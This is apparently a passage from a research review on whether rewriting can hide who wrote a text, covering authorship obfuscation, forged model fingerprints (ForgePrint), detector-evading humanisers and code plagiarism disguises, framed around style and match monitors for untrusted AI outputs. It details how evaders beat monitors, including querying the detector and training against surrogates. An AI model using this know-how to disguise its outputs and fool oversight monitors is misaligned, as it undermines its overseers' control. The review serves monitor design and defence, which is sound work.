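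How well a rewrite hides someone's style depends on the pairing of author and model. The idea that some people simply have a style that is hard to hide doesn't explain the results for individual authors well. One business reviewer scored 0.04 after LLaMA-3.1's rewrites and 0.84 after GPT-4's, while another scored 0.65 and 0.05. If each author could use whichever of the two models worked better for them, 12 of the 25 would score 0.20 or lower, and the average would fall to 0.42. However, they would need to see the verifier's results to know which model to choose.

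Shokri and colleagues then tried to reduce the unevenness. They found the stylistic feature that most helped to identify each author, such as the frequency of commas, and asked the models to change it. With GPT-4, the simpler verifier's average F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on film reviews and from 0.68 to 0.55 on blog posts. LLaMA-3.1's results were mixed. The researchers conclude that tailoring makes success more even, because the test then found no significant split for either model. This holds for LLaMA-3.1, but GPT-4's p-values fell, from 0.270 to 0.061 with the simpler verifier, which is closer to a significant split.

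The experiment didn't measure whether the rewrites preserved the original meaning. Shokri and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA-3.1 may have hidden authors better because it changed more of the content.

### Hiding, imitating and checking in turn

In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) tested four commercial models on hiding an author's style, imitating it, and verifying who wrote a text. The texts were speeches by US presidents, posts from the question-and-answer site Quora, and student essays. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was best at hiding and verification when they tested each task separately, while GPT-4o-mini was best at imitation.

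They then alternated imitation and obfuscation for five rounds, feeding each output into the next step. In one series, the verifier recognised the author of 96% of the original texts and 52% of the texts after the first obfuscation. The next imitation raised the figure to 71%, and another obfuscation lowered it to 50%. Each later imitation recovered less. Imitation can therefore partly undo obfuscation, but repeated rewriting gradually removes the author's style.

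These figures are hard to apply to rewriting, because the instructions asked for a continuation of the text in a different style, not a new version of the same content. The topics drifted, and after several rounds words like "progress", "together" and "resilience" had replaced much of the talk of Iraq, jobs and health care in the presidential speeches. A commercial detector of AI-written text also classified most of the later Quora posts and essays as machine-made, so they would have stood out.

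The verifier was weak too. In a separate check, o3-mini had to sort 20 texts, ten by the author and ten by other people. On the student essays, it had a detection rate of 0.70 and a precision of 0.50, so it accepted about seven texts by the author and seven by others, which is no better than guessing. On the speeches it did better, accepting about eight by the author and four by others. A low recognition rate after obfuscation is weaker evidence that the obfuscation worked when the verifier often misclassifies unaltered writing.

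### Two experiments from 2026

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, measured how well rewriting hid a text's author and how closely it preserved the text's meaning. They gave a language model five samples of an author's writing and had it describe the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then used this description to rewrite other texts by the same author without those habits. It had no access to the system used to identify authors. The tests covered 15,070 blog posts by ten authors and 3,959 Google reviews by nine.

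The main rewriter was a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. Khan and colleagues also tried MiniCPM, a model of similar size, and gave Llama two simpler instructions, one asking for a neutral style and one for an ordinary paraphrase. Similarity here is the cosine between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, averaged over three encoders.

| Rewrite | Blogs: F1 | Blogs: similarity | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: similarity |
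|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| MiniCPM, style description | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Llama, ordinary paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Llama, neutral style | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama, style description | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The style description added little to a plain request for neutral style. In both collections, rewrites that hid the author better also resembled the original less, but similarity alone doesn't determine how well a rewrite hides its author. On the blogs, an older paraphrasing method with a similarity of 0.71 left F1 at 0.47, compared with 0.26 for Llama at almost the same similarity. Llama's prose was also far more fluent by an automatic measure, and its blog rewrites scored about the same as the originals.

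Some of the concealment may have come from losing content, and Khan and colleagues note that a falling F1 can reflect lost content as well as hidden style. They used a second measure that penalises the loss of rare, informative words, and Llama's score on it got worse as the author became harder to identify. But this measure also counts a good synonym as a loss, so the worse score doesn't prove that content was lost. One of their examples is clearer evidence. The original blogger mentioned an article on "human stupidity", and the rewrite made it a piece about "human behavior patterns", which hides the writer's bluntness but also changes the subject of the article.

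They also retrained the identifier on rewritten texts. Its F1 on the reviews rose from 0.21 to 0.35, still less than half the original 0.77.

Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, reports a much smaller experiment in which rewording failed to hide the author. He made 15 altered versions of one essay by the programmer Eric Hughes and used a standard stylometry program to choose among three possible authors. Seven versions were only reworded, using back-translation, a paraphrasing program, a language model or some combination of these, and the program attributed all seven to Hughes. It got the other eight wrong, but those also had changes to the underlying characters, which Dilworth says ordinary text cleaning could remove.

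The test was unusually hard on the rewriter because the program's training texts included the original essay, and all seven reworded versions were closest to it. If that essay is excluded from the published distances, the nearest text is still by Hughes in all seven cases, though only narrowly in one. One essay is too few to estimate how often rewording fails, and Dilworth did not measure whether the reworded versions kept the essay's meaning.

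### Comparing the results

The table sets the main results side by side. PAN's scoring has no simple before and after, so its programs are not in it.

| Experiment | Identification before | Identification after | Meaning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues, people hiding their style | Over 95% accuracy | Chance | No original to compare |
| Altakrori and colleagues, back-translation, 10 volunteers | 77.6% accuracy | 64.2% | About 91% of the maximum on question answering |
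| Altakrori and colleagues, back-translation, 10 Reuters authors | 67.3% accuracy | 65.3% | Not measured |
| Shokri and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1 | F1 0.94 | 0.50 | Not measured |
| Shokri and colleagues, GPT-4 | F1 0.94 | 0.63 | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, first obfuscation in one series | 96% accuracy | 52% | No fixed content |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama, blogs | F1 0.66 | 0.26 | Cosine 0.70 |
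| Khan and colleagues, Llama, reviews | F1 0.77 | 0.21 | Cosine 0.71 |
| Khan and colleagues, MiniCPM, reviews | F1 0.77 | 0.48 | Cosine 0.89 |
| Dilworth, seven reworded versions | Not reported | 7 of 7 correct | Not measured |

These numbers aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. An accuracy of 20% is twice chance with ten candidate authors but equal to chance with five. F1 and accuracy measure different things, and some identifiers chose from a list while others gave a yes-or-no answer. The texts ranged from blog posts of about 40 words to essays of about 500, and a short text gives an identifier less evidence. The two measures of meaning also use different scales, and a cosine of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the content survived.

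A style monitor that judges one text at a time is nonetheless vulnerable. In the experiments by Shokri and Khan and their colleagues, a single pass through a language model cut F1 by a quarter to three quarters. The models they used are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about content, but it would not necessarily hide authors better, since GPT-4 hid them less well than a much smaller model did.

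A rewriter can't rely on evading the monitor either. More than half of the authors in the experiment by Shokri and colleagues remained easy to recognise, and without access to the monitor they would have had no way of knowing. An operator can improve the odds of detection by training the monitor on rewritten texts, combining identifiers that count different features, and pooling many texts from the same source. The detection rate at an acceptable false positive rate is harder to predict, because it can't be worked out from an average accuracy or F1.

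These experiments give only indirect evidence about match monitors, because hiding a style is meant to leave the content intact. Back-translation defeated an author identifier that counted parts of speech but had no effect on one that counted words. Dilworth's reworded essays stayed closest to their source even by a crude comparison of common words.

The cosine similarities that Khan and colleagues report come closest to a direct test of a match monitor. A monitor that used their averaged score with a threshold of 0.80 would miss the typical Llama rewrite, which scores about 0.70, and flag the typical MiniCPM rewrite, which scores 0.82 or 0.89. But the test is circular because this cosine is also their main measure of whether a rewrite preserves meaning. The Llama rewrites may have scored low partly because they had lost content.

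## Experiments on disguising which language model wrote a text

Language models also have recognisable styles, and a model disguising its style is closer to a monitored AI than a person disguising theirs. The operator of an output monitor usually already knows that a machine wrote the text and needs to know which one. For example, a style monitor could check that a summary attributed to a small trusted model came from that model and not from a stronger one. Many of the experiments measure only whether a text can be identified as AI-written, because that is what schools and publishers want to know, but they still test whether rewriting can remove a model's stylistic habits.

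### Where a model's habits come from

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

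Word choice provides much of the signal. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a classifier trained on the resulting texts was still 88.9% accurate. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other models, and ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall". Layout also helps identify the model. With all text masked except headings, lists, bold type and similar markers, a classifier was 73.1% accurate.

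These habits come largely from training data. Sun and colleagues trained two different open models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of one model on the outputs of two others, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Models from the same family are harder to separate. A classifier choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A style monitor would therefore have more trouble if the trusted model were a smaller model from the same family as the untrusted one.

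Sun and colleagues tested how far the habits survive rewriting by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase the responses, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in a paragraph. Accuracy was 91.4% on the paraphrases, 91.8% on the translations and 58.1% on the summaries. Their explanation is that the models' responses also differ in content. For instance, ChatGPT tends to add background and detail, while Claude keeps to the main points, and a paraphrase that preserves the content preserves this difference.

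However, they trained a new classifier for each kind of rewrite, on texts the same model had rewritten in the same way. The result shows that a paraphrase still contains information about its source, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary outputs would detect it.

### ForgePrint

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested classifiers trained only on ordinary outputs. Their system, ForgePrint, rewrites one model's summary so that a classifier attributes it to another model of the rewriter's choice. They had inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, so a classifier could not rely on differences in topic.

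The researchers split the documents into two non-overlapping sets. They used one to train the classifiers that would evaluate the attack, with four types of classifier for each kind of document. They used the other to develop the attack, which included training a surrogate for the evaluation classifiers, which the attack never queried. On unaltered summaries, the evaluation classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time on average, ranging from 75.9% on chats to 96.6% on scientific papers.

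ForgePrint uses a teacher model and a student model. The teacher, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma, wrote several rewrites of each summary, guided by a few examples and a list of stylistic differences between the source and target models. The surrogate then selected the rewrite that looked most like the target. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, learned from these selections to produce a rewrite in one pass. A final round of training rewarded the student's attempts first for factual accuracy and then for resemblance to the target.

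The scoring classifiers attributed 85.7% of the student's rewrites to the wrong model, and 60.8% of all rewrites to the chosen target. On untouched summaries, they would attribute 14.1% to the wrong model, an average of about 4.7% for each of the three other models. Guessing would attribute 75% to the wrong model and 25% to the target, so the classifiers identified the source of the rewrites less often than guessing would.

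Hiding a text's source model is much easier than making the text pass as a target model's. DIPPER, the 2023 paraphraser, does not take the target into account, yet the classifiers failed to identify the source of 61.3% of its rewrites. They attributed only 20.4% to the target. Sun and colleagues found a much higher accuracy on paraphrases, 91.4%, but their classifiers had been trained on paraphrases and these had not. The models, texts and paraphrasers also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

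The student successfully imitated the target model 70.2% of the time on news, 67.4% on how-to articles, 58.5% on chats and 47.2% on scientific papers. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three. Rewrites aimed at Claude succeeded about 70% of the time on news but only 5% on scientific papers. Layout is a likely reason. In one published example, Claude summarised a physics paper with headings, numbered points and bullets, and the student turned this into a single dense paragraph. A rewriter that tends to remove such formatting can hide Claude's style but will struggle to imitate it.

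The student also left traces of its own. When Yuan and colleagues gave the classifiers "Gemma" as a fifth option, success on news was 41.4%, compared with 70.4% when the fifth option was "human". The traces seem to be common to open models rather than specific to Gemma, because classifiers with a "Qwen" label assigned many of the same rewrites to Qwen. Further training could remove the traces, raising a 9-billion-parameter student's success against classifiers with a Gemma label from 19.0% to 69.3%.

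### How much meaning ForgePrint keeps

The student's rewrites had an average AlignScore of 0.659, which here measures how well the original document supports the rewritten summary. This figure is hard to interpret because Yuan and colleagues give no score for the four commercial models' untouched summaries. The only untouched summaries they score are Gemma's summaries of news stories, in a separate experiment. Rewriting those to resemble a commercial model's lowered the score from 0.674 to 0.550, or about 18%. The student in that experiment had extra training, so the same loss may not apply to the main result.

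When used in only this direction, AlignScore also misses omissions, such as the viral 40-yard free kick that the student dropped from Grok's summary of a football story.

The results were less favourable in a separate check of whether the original stories supported the rewrites. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that was not used in training, read 720 news rewrites from each method and passed those that the original story supported with at most minor problems. The last column below shows the share of rewrites that both reached the target and passed, calculated by multiplying the pass rate by the success rate among the rewrites that passed.

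| Rewriter | Credited to the target | Passed the check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 26B, prompt with five examples | 36.8% | 63.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 26B, prompt without matched examples | 39.3% | 22.3% | 6.8% |
| ForgePrint teacher | 53.3% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| ForgePrint student | 69.3% | 37.1% | 26.2% |

By this combined measure, the teacher does much better than the student, and the student is barely better than a prompt with five examples. Mistakes in the original summaries can't be the main cause of the student's failures, because the teacher started from the same summaries and passed twice as often. Nobody has compared this judge with human raters, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the student's headline success rate clearly overstates how often it produces a faithful summary that is attributed to the wrong model.

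The classifiers had an unusually hard task because they had never trained on rewritten texts, and Yuan and colleagues did not test any that had. An operator could produce such training data cheaply, since the student's rewrites cost about 1.2 cents per thousand on a rented consumer graphics card.

### Paraphrase and the detectors of 2023

DIPPER was first tested against detectors that separate AI-written text from human writing. One, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model then assigns it a lower probability. AI-written text tends to use wordings that a model rates as highly probable, so most changes lower the probability sharply. The drop is smaller in human text. Another detector looked for a watermark. A watermarked model favours words from a secret list as it writes, and the detector counts how many of the text's words are on that list.

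Krishna and colleagues set every detector to a false positive rate of 1% and ran each text through DIPPER once. With text from the early model GPT2-XL, the heaviest rewriting, which both reworded and reordered the content, cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% and the watermark detector's from 100% to 57.2%. At that setting, 94.3% of the rewrites scored above the P-SP cut-off of 0.76. The human raters saw no rewrites from that setting, but they did see rewrites with the same amount of rewording and no reordering, of which DetectGPT caught 8.7%.

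DetectGPT did poorly on larger models even without paraphrasing. It detected 14.3% of the unaltered text from OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, and none from GPT-3.5.

### Later detectors and commercial humanisers

Later results are mixed. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), researchers had a small Qwen model paraphrase 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. No detector's AUROC fell after a light paraphrase, which the researchers attribute to the small model adding its own patterns. A second, heavier paraphrase moved many texts' scores towards the middle of the scale, but not as far as the scores of human writing. The detection rate at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 then diverged from the AUROC, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on a fixed threshold.

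Humanisers are commercial programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) covers 2,568 texts before and after rewriting by one humaniser, Undetectable AI. In the data from 2023 to 2025, the average score from Pangram, a commercial detector, fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale where higher means more likely AI. The rank correlation between Pangram's scores and those of GPTZero, another commercial detector, fell from 0.74 to 0.19. The humanised texts had fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary.

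Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, got a very different result for the same brand, Undetectable AI. They audited 11 humanisers from a public leaderboard's October 2026 round, in which seven commercial detectors gave each output a probability of being human-written. Undetectable AI averaged only 0.13, while the most evasive tool averaged 0.96. The texts and most of the detectors differed between the two studies, and the detectors may have improved in the meantime. A humaniser's success rate in one study does not reliably predict its success in another.

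Wang and colleagues also compared the numbers, names and quoted passages in each text before and after rewriting. Depending on the tool, rewriting changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the 20 documents that contained any. Reworded quotations accounted for much of this, but the range was still 11% to 58% when counting only numbers and names. The most evasive tools did not reliably lose more details than the others.

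Wang and colleagues' test of an open humaniser with 12 billion parameters is better evidence of what a careful rewriter can keep. On passages from US government agencies, the humaniser lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, but it reworded most quotations despite being instructed not to. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are newer statistical detectors that score how predictable a text is to a language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 8% of the rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT caught 20%. Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, caught 57%. The researchers set the thresholds on the same human texts they used for testing, so the rates in practice could differ.

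The statistical detectors also did badly on undisguised text by newer models, as had happened with GPT-3.5 in 2023. On drafts by GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both detectors had an AUROC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing, even though the prompt had asked for stereotypical AI prose.

### Style detectors and disguises

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested a detector that learns a model's style from a few examples. It uses an encoder trained to give texts by the same author similar embeddings, whatever their subject. The detector scored new texts by how closely their style matched 100 undisguised texts from the models under test. For comparison, the researchers built a second detector that used the same examples but measured cosine similarity between embeddings from an ordinary encoder of meaning. The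 table gives the AUROC of each detector on Reddit comments. TinyStyler is a small program that rewrites a text in the style of a given author.

| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning encoder | Style encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

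TinyStyler weakened the style detector most but made both statistical detectors considerably stronger. DIPPER also made them stronger, although three years earlier it had left DetectGPT able to detect very little. An operator who ran both a style detector and a statistical one would therefore catch some disguised texts that one detector alone would miss. The style detector's use of samples of the model's writing would give it an unfair advantage in a school, but a company that monitors its own model has as many samples as it wants. The meaning encoder did much worse with the same samples, so giving a match monitor examples isn't enough to make it a good style monitor.

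Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that evaded every detector they tried on single texts. They argue that training a model to sound generally human fails because individual people's styles differ and there is no general human style. Their rewriter, based on a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, imitates a specific person's style from 16 writing samples and is also trained against a detector of its own outputs. When they averaged the scores of several texts, five blog posts were enough to detect it, but it still evaded detection with as many as 50 Reddit comments, the kind of text it was trained on.

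The average cosine similarity between original and rewrite was 0.85, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o mini's plain paraphrases. The rewrites may have lost more meaning than these scores indicate, because the rewriter chose among its drafts using the same encoder that produced the scores. The rewrites might also be conspicuous outside social media. For example, one begins "Lol yea", which would look odd in an engineering report.

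ForgePrint also worked because it aimed at one particular style. Yuan and colleagues did not test it against a style encoder, and they trained their classifiers only on untouched summaries, so it is unclear whether a detector like this one would have caught more of the student's rewrites.

### Experienced human readers

People who often use language models for writing can be very good at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five such people to read 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Their majority vote mislabeled only one article, an AI-written one, as human. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did no better than chance.

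The table shows the percentage of AI-written articles that the readers and four automatic detectors caught. Each figure is based on 30 articles. OpenAI's o1-pro, one of the strongest models of its time, wrote the humanised articles, following instructions meant to help them escape detection.

| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
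| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 23.3 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 |

The readers relied on overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", but also on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, which usually survive paraphrasing. Individual readers were much less reliable than the group's vote. One of the five caught none of the humanised articles, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written articles in the same batch.

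Each reader earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article, which is affordable for rechecking suspicious texts but not for checking every output. Russell and colleagues tried to automate detection by writing a guide based on the readers' explanations and giving it to GPT-4o. With the guide, GPT-4o caught at least 97% of the ordinary articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only one of the 30 humanised ones. A weaker model with good written instructions may therefore be a poor substitute for the readers. These results are nearly two years old, and readers may find text by the models of late 2026 harder to spot.

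### Evaders that know the detector

Knowing which detector will be used helps a rewriter greatly against some detectors and hardly at all against others. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained three open models to prefer whichever of their own outputs a chosen detector rated as more human. Training against Fast-DetectGPT cut its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. It also cut the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.66 to 0.34, because Binoculars relies on similar features. The style detector's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and training directly against that detector had no greater effect.

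An operator could still make use of an AUROC of 0.35 by reversing the detector and flagging the texts that look most human, which would raise the AUROC to 0.65. To prevent this, an evader would have to aim for 0.5.

Knowing a similar detector gives a smaller advantage. ForgePrint's surrogate was a RoBERTa classifier, a common type. On news, the student reached its target 76.3% of the time against the scoring classifier of that type and 68.1% of the time on average against the other three. When the surrogate chose among the teacher's drafts, the teacher succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% when the choice was random. This difference understates the surrogate's contribution, because the surrogate had also helped select the style rules behind those drafts.

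A rewriter that understands what detectors respond to may not need access to any detector. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, by Xu, Zhong and colleagues, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. GPTZero gave continuations by the base Llama-3-8B an average probability of 96.7% of being human, compared with 30.3% for those by the instruction-trained version. The researchers conclude that commercial detectors pick up traces of instruction training more than features common to all machine text.

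Xu and colleagues then lightly trained base models to paraphrase and ran the same text through them for up to ten rounds. This method struck a better balance between preserving meaning and evading GPTZero and Pangram than StealthRL, a rewriter trained against open detectors, but the meaning drifted further with each round. The researchers did not compare it with a rewriter trained directly against GPTZero or Pangram, which might have done better.

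Training against a stand-in detector can also teach a rewriter to write more simply. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry in a contest to evade unseen detectors. The team trained a model against a detector from an earlier contest, and the model achieved high evasion rates by simplifying its language, without developing a more elaborate human style. Simplification could be harmless in a news summary but could remove necessary qualifications from a technical report.

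An evader who can query the monitor itself can also write several versions and keep one that passes. Krishna and colleagues deliberately did not test this and used DIPPER's first attempt every time, so their results understate what an evader with such access could do.

Most of the rewriters were also small. DIPPER has 11 billion parameters, the open humaniser 12 billion, the Mistral-based rewriter 7 billion and ForgePrint's student 4 billion. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 could do, although this is an inference from model size and not an experimental result. Those models would probably lose fewer details, as ForgePrint's teacher did compared with its much smaller student. It is less certain that they would also hide their own habits better, because the student, which was trained for that one task, was better than the teacher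 at passing as another model.

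## Experiments on program code, where meaning can be tested

One kind of meaning in a program is what it does, and researchers can check this directly by running the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. With prose, they have to estimate how much of the meaning the rewrite preserves.

However, two programs can pass the same tests without being equivalent. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four is right for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but wrong for 2100. Tests also can't detect differences in parts of a program that they never run.

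### Two functions that do the same thing

These two Java functions both add up a list of whole numbers.

```
int total(int[] prices) {
  int sum = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
    int p = prices[i];
    sum += p;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

```
int addUp(int[] costs) {
  int result = 0;
  int k = 0;
  while (k < costs.length) {
    result += costs[k];
    k++;
  }
  return result;
}
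```

They have only three of their fourteen different words in common ("int", "length" and "return"). Software that looks for copied code usually ignores names, so it would not be misled by that. It turns each program into a list of tokens, which record only what kind of element comes next, and looks for runs of tokens that appear in both lists. With a simplified set of tokens, the functions look like this:

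| First function | Second function | Both after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| method start | method start | method start |
| declaration | declaration | declaration |
| loop start | declaration | declaration |
| declaration | loop start | loop start |
| assignment | assignment | assignment |
| declaration | assignment | assignment |
| assignment | loop end | loop end |
| loop end | return | return |
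| return | method end | method end |
| method end | | |

The longest run the two functions share is four tokens, from the last assignment to the end of the method. Detectors ignore short runs because unrelated programs share many of them. The two functions score 0% when the minimum run length is five tokens and 42% when it is four.

Normalising means converting both programs to a standard form before comparing them. Two rules are enough here. One turns every "for" loop into a "while" loop, and the other substitutes a variable's value for the variable if the program reads it only once. The first function then has the same structure as the second, and the score is 100%.

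### Hiding who wrote a program

Programmers have habits too, such as preferring one kind of loop or reusing the same variable names. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) tested whether software could disguise these habits. It used 1,632 C++ files from Google's 2017 Code Jam contest, written by 204 programmers who had each solved the same eight problems, so a classifier couldn't tell the programmers apart by topic.

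They rebuilt two published classifiers, trained each on seven of the problems and tested it on the eighth. One used the code's grammatical structure as well as its words and symbols, and identified the right author 90.4% of the time. The other used only the words and symbols, and was right 88.4% of the time.

The rewriter could make 36 kinds of edit. It could also submit drafts to the classifier and see the score for every candidate author, and it searched for a short series of edits that changed which author the classifier named. It succeeded on about 99% of the files that the classifiers had got right, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 1%. It usually changed fewer than five lines of a file, and the files averaged 74 lines. Fifteen students and professionals tried to pick out the altered files and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

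Quiring and colleagues designed each edit to preserve what the program does, then ran every rewritten file on the contest's test input and got the same output every time. But one edit replaces a text variable of any length with one of a fixed size. A program with that edit could pass the contest's test and still fail on a longer input, and Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't guarantee strict equivalence.

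The rewriter did much better when it could see the classifier's scores. With them, it successfully imitated a particular programmer 77% of the time against the first classifier. When it could only practise on a substitute trained on other files, it succeeded 52% of the time, although the researchers also had less training data in that test. They didn't report how often it could hide an author's identity without seeing the scores, which should be easier than imitation. The classifiers were trained only on unaltered code.

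Early general-purpose language models were less dependable at this. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to disguise programmers' styles and found it hard to keep the code working.

### A plagiarism detector with a 25% cut-off

Moss, a free web service that many universities use to check programming homework, is a match monitor. It compares short runs of tokens and reports the percentage of matching lines in each pair of programs. Teachers then look at the pairs with high scores.

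Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020), in *Mossad*, built a program that disguises a copied solution by adding lines that don't change its result but break up the runs of code that Moss matches. They tested it on three C assignments with 390 student solutions in total, and treated any score above 25% as suspicious. Teachers in their survey used an average cut-off of 30%.

They made five disguised copies for each assignment. Reported pairs that included one of these copies averaged 15.4%, and none scored above 24%. Pairs of honest solutions averaged 26.2%, but Moss lists only the 250 most similar pairs, so a typical honest pair would score below that average. The disguised copies were bound to score low because the program kept querying Moss until they did. Their scores are therefore less informative than the fact that the process usually took less than eight minutes and did not damage the code.

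Copies made to get past Moss also did well against two detectors that the program had never queried. None scored above 38% on Fett, where honest pairs averaged 45%. On Sherlock, one copy reached 61%, but the copies averaged 6%.

The evidence that these copies kept their function is unusually strong. The program accepted an added line only if the original and altered versions compiled to identical object code, the instructions that the computer runs. Identical object code guarantees the same behaviour on every input, which no set of tests can do. Thirty doctoral students training as teaching assistants also rated the copies about as readable as real homework, and none reported anything suspicious.

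### Normalising before the comparison

Devore-McDonald and Berger tested a defence based on the same compiler check. They compiled all the homework with heavy optimisation, which strips out lines that do nothing, and used Moss to compare the results. This undid the disguise on all three assignments. However, compilers add standard code to every program, which produces false matches, and a teacher has to trace each match back to the original code by hand.

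Later work builds normalisation into the detector. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) tested two additions to JPlag, a widely used open-source detector. Token sequence normalisation traces the dependencies between a program's steps, deletes the steps that affect nothing and puts the rest in a standard order. Subsequence match merging joins neighbouring matches separated by only a small gap, after the comparison has been made.

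The table shows the median percentage similarity between disguised copies and their sources for one assignment, a noughts-and-crosses game with 626 student solutions. The refactored copies came from a program that restructures code without changing what it does. The figures for unrelated solutions follow from the differences that Sağlam and Schmid report.

| Pair | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
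|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with added lines | 5.3 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Refactored copy | 13.9 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| Copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 38.1 |
| Unrelated solutions | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Normalisation almost completely undoes the effect of added lines but does nothing against the other disguises, which it wasn't designed to counter. Merging helps a little against every disguise. Sağlam and Schmid give similarities instead of detection rates because they consider any single cut-off arbitrary, so the table doesn't show how many copies a teacher would catch.

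GPT-4 disguised programs less effectively and less consistently than the mechanical methods. Across five assignments, the median similarity of its rewrites to their sources ranged from 20% to 67%. On the C++ assignment where it did best, the two defences together left the median almost unchanged, at 19%. GPT-4's rewrites were also not guaranteed to work, so some of the low scores may come from rewrites that changed what the program did.

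Detecting refactored copies requires rules specific to refactoring. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes Nocte, which turns each program into a graph of its structure and applies 14 transformations, including the two in the example above. With Nocte, the median similarity of refactored copies was 76 to 92 percentage points above that of unrelated programs, compared with 23 to 39 points with match merging. The test favoured Nocte because the refactoring program made only the kinds of change that Nocte can address. Nocte made almost no practical difference on programs that GPT-4 had rewritten.

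Compiling code before comparing it may work better against language models. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models rewrite 352 Java files. They then compiled the results and compared the sets of short instruction sequences they contained. Their score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of innocent pairs correctly passed, averaged 0.946 with the best similarity measure.

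That figure would probably be lower in practice. Fedorov and colleagues chose the threshold on the same files they tested, and their innocent pairs came from different projects, which made them easy to tell apart. They also checked only that the rewrites compiled, not that they behaved like the originals. Of the three models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote the code that was hardest to detect and also made the fewest compilation errors, so it didn't evade detection by breaking more programs.

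### Whole projects rewritten by coding agents

In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a popular Python library, released a new version, written with a coding agent, under a more permissive licence. The original author objected that the new version was still bound by the old licence. The maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions.

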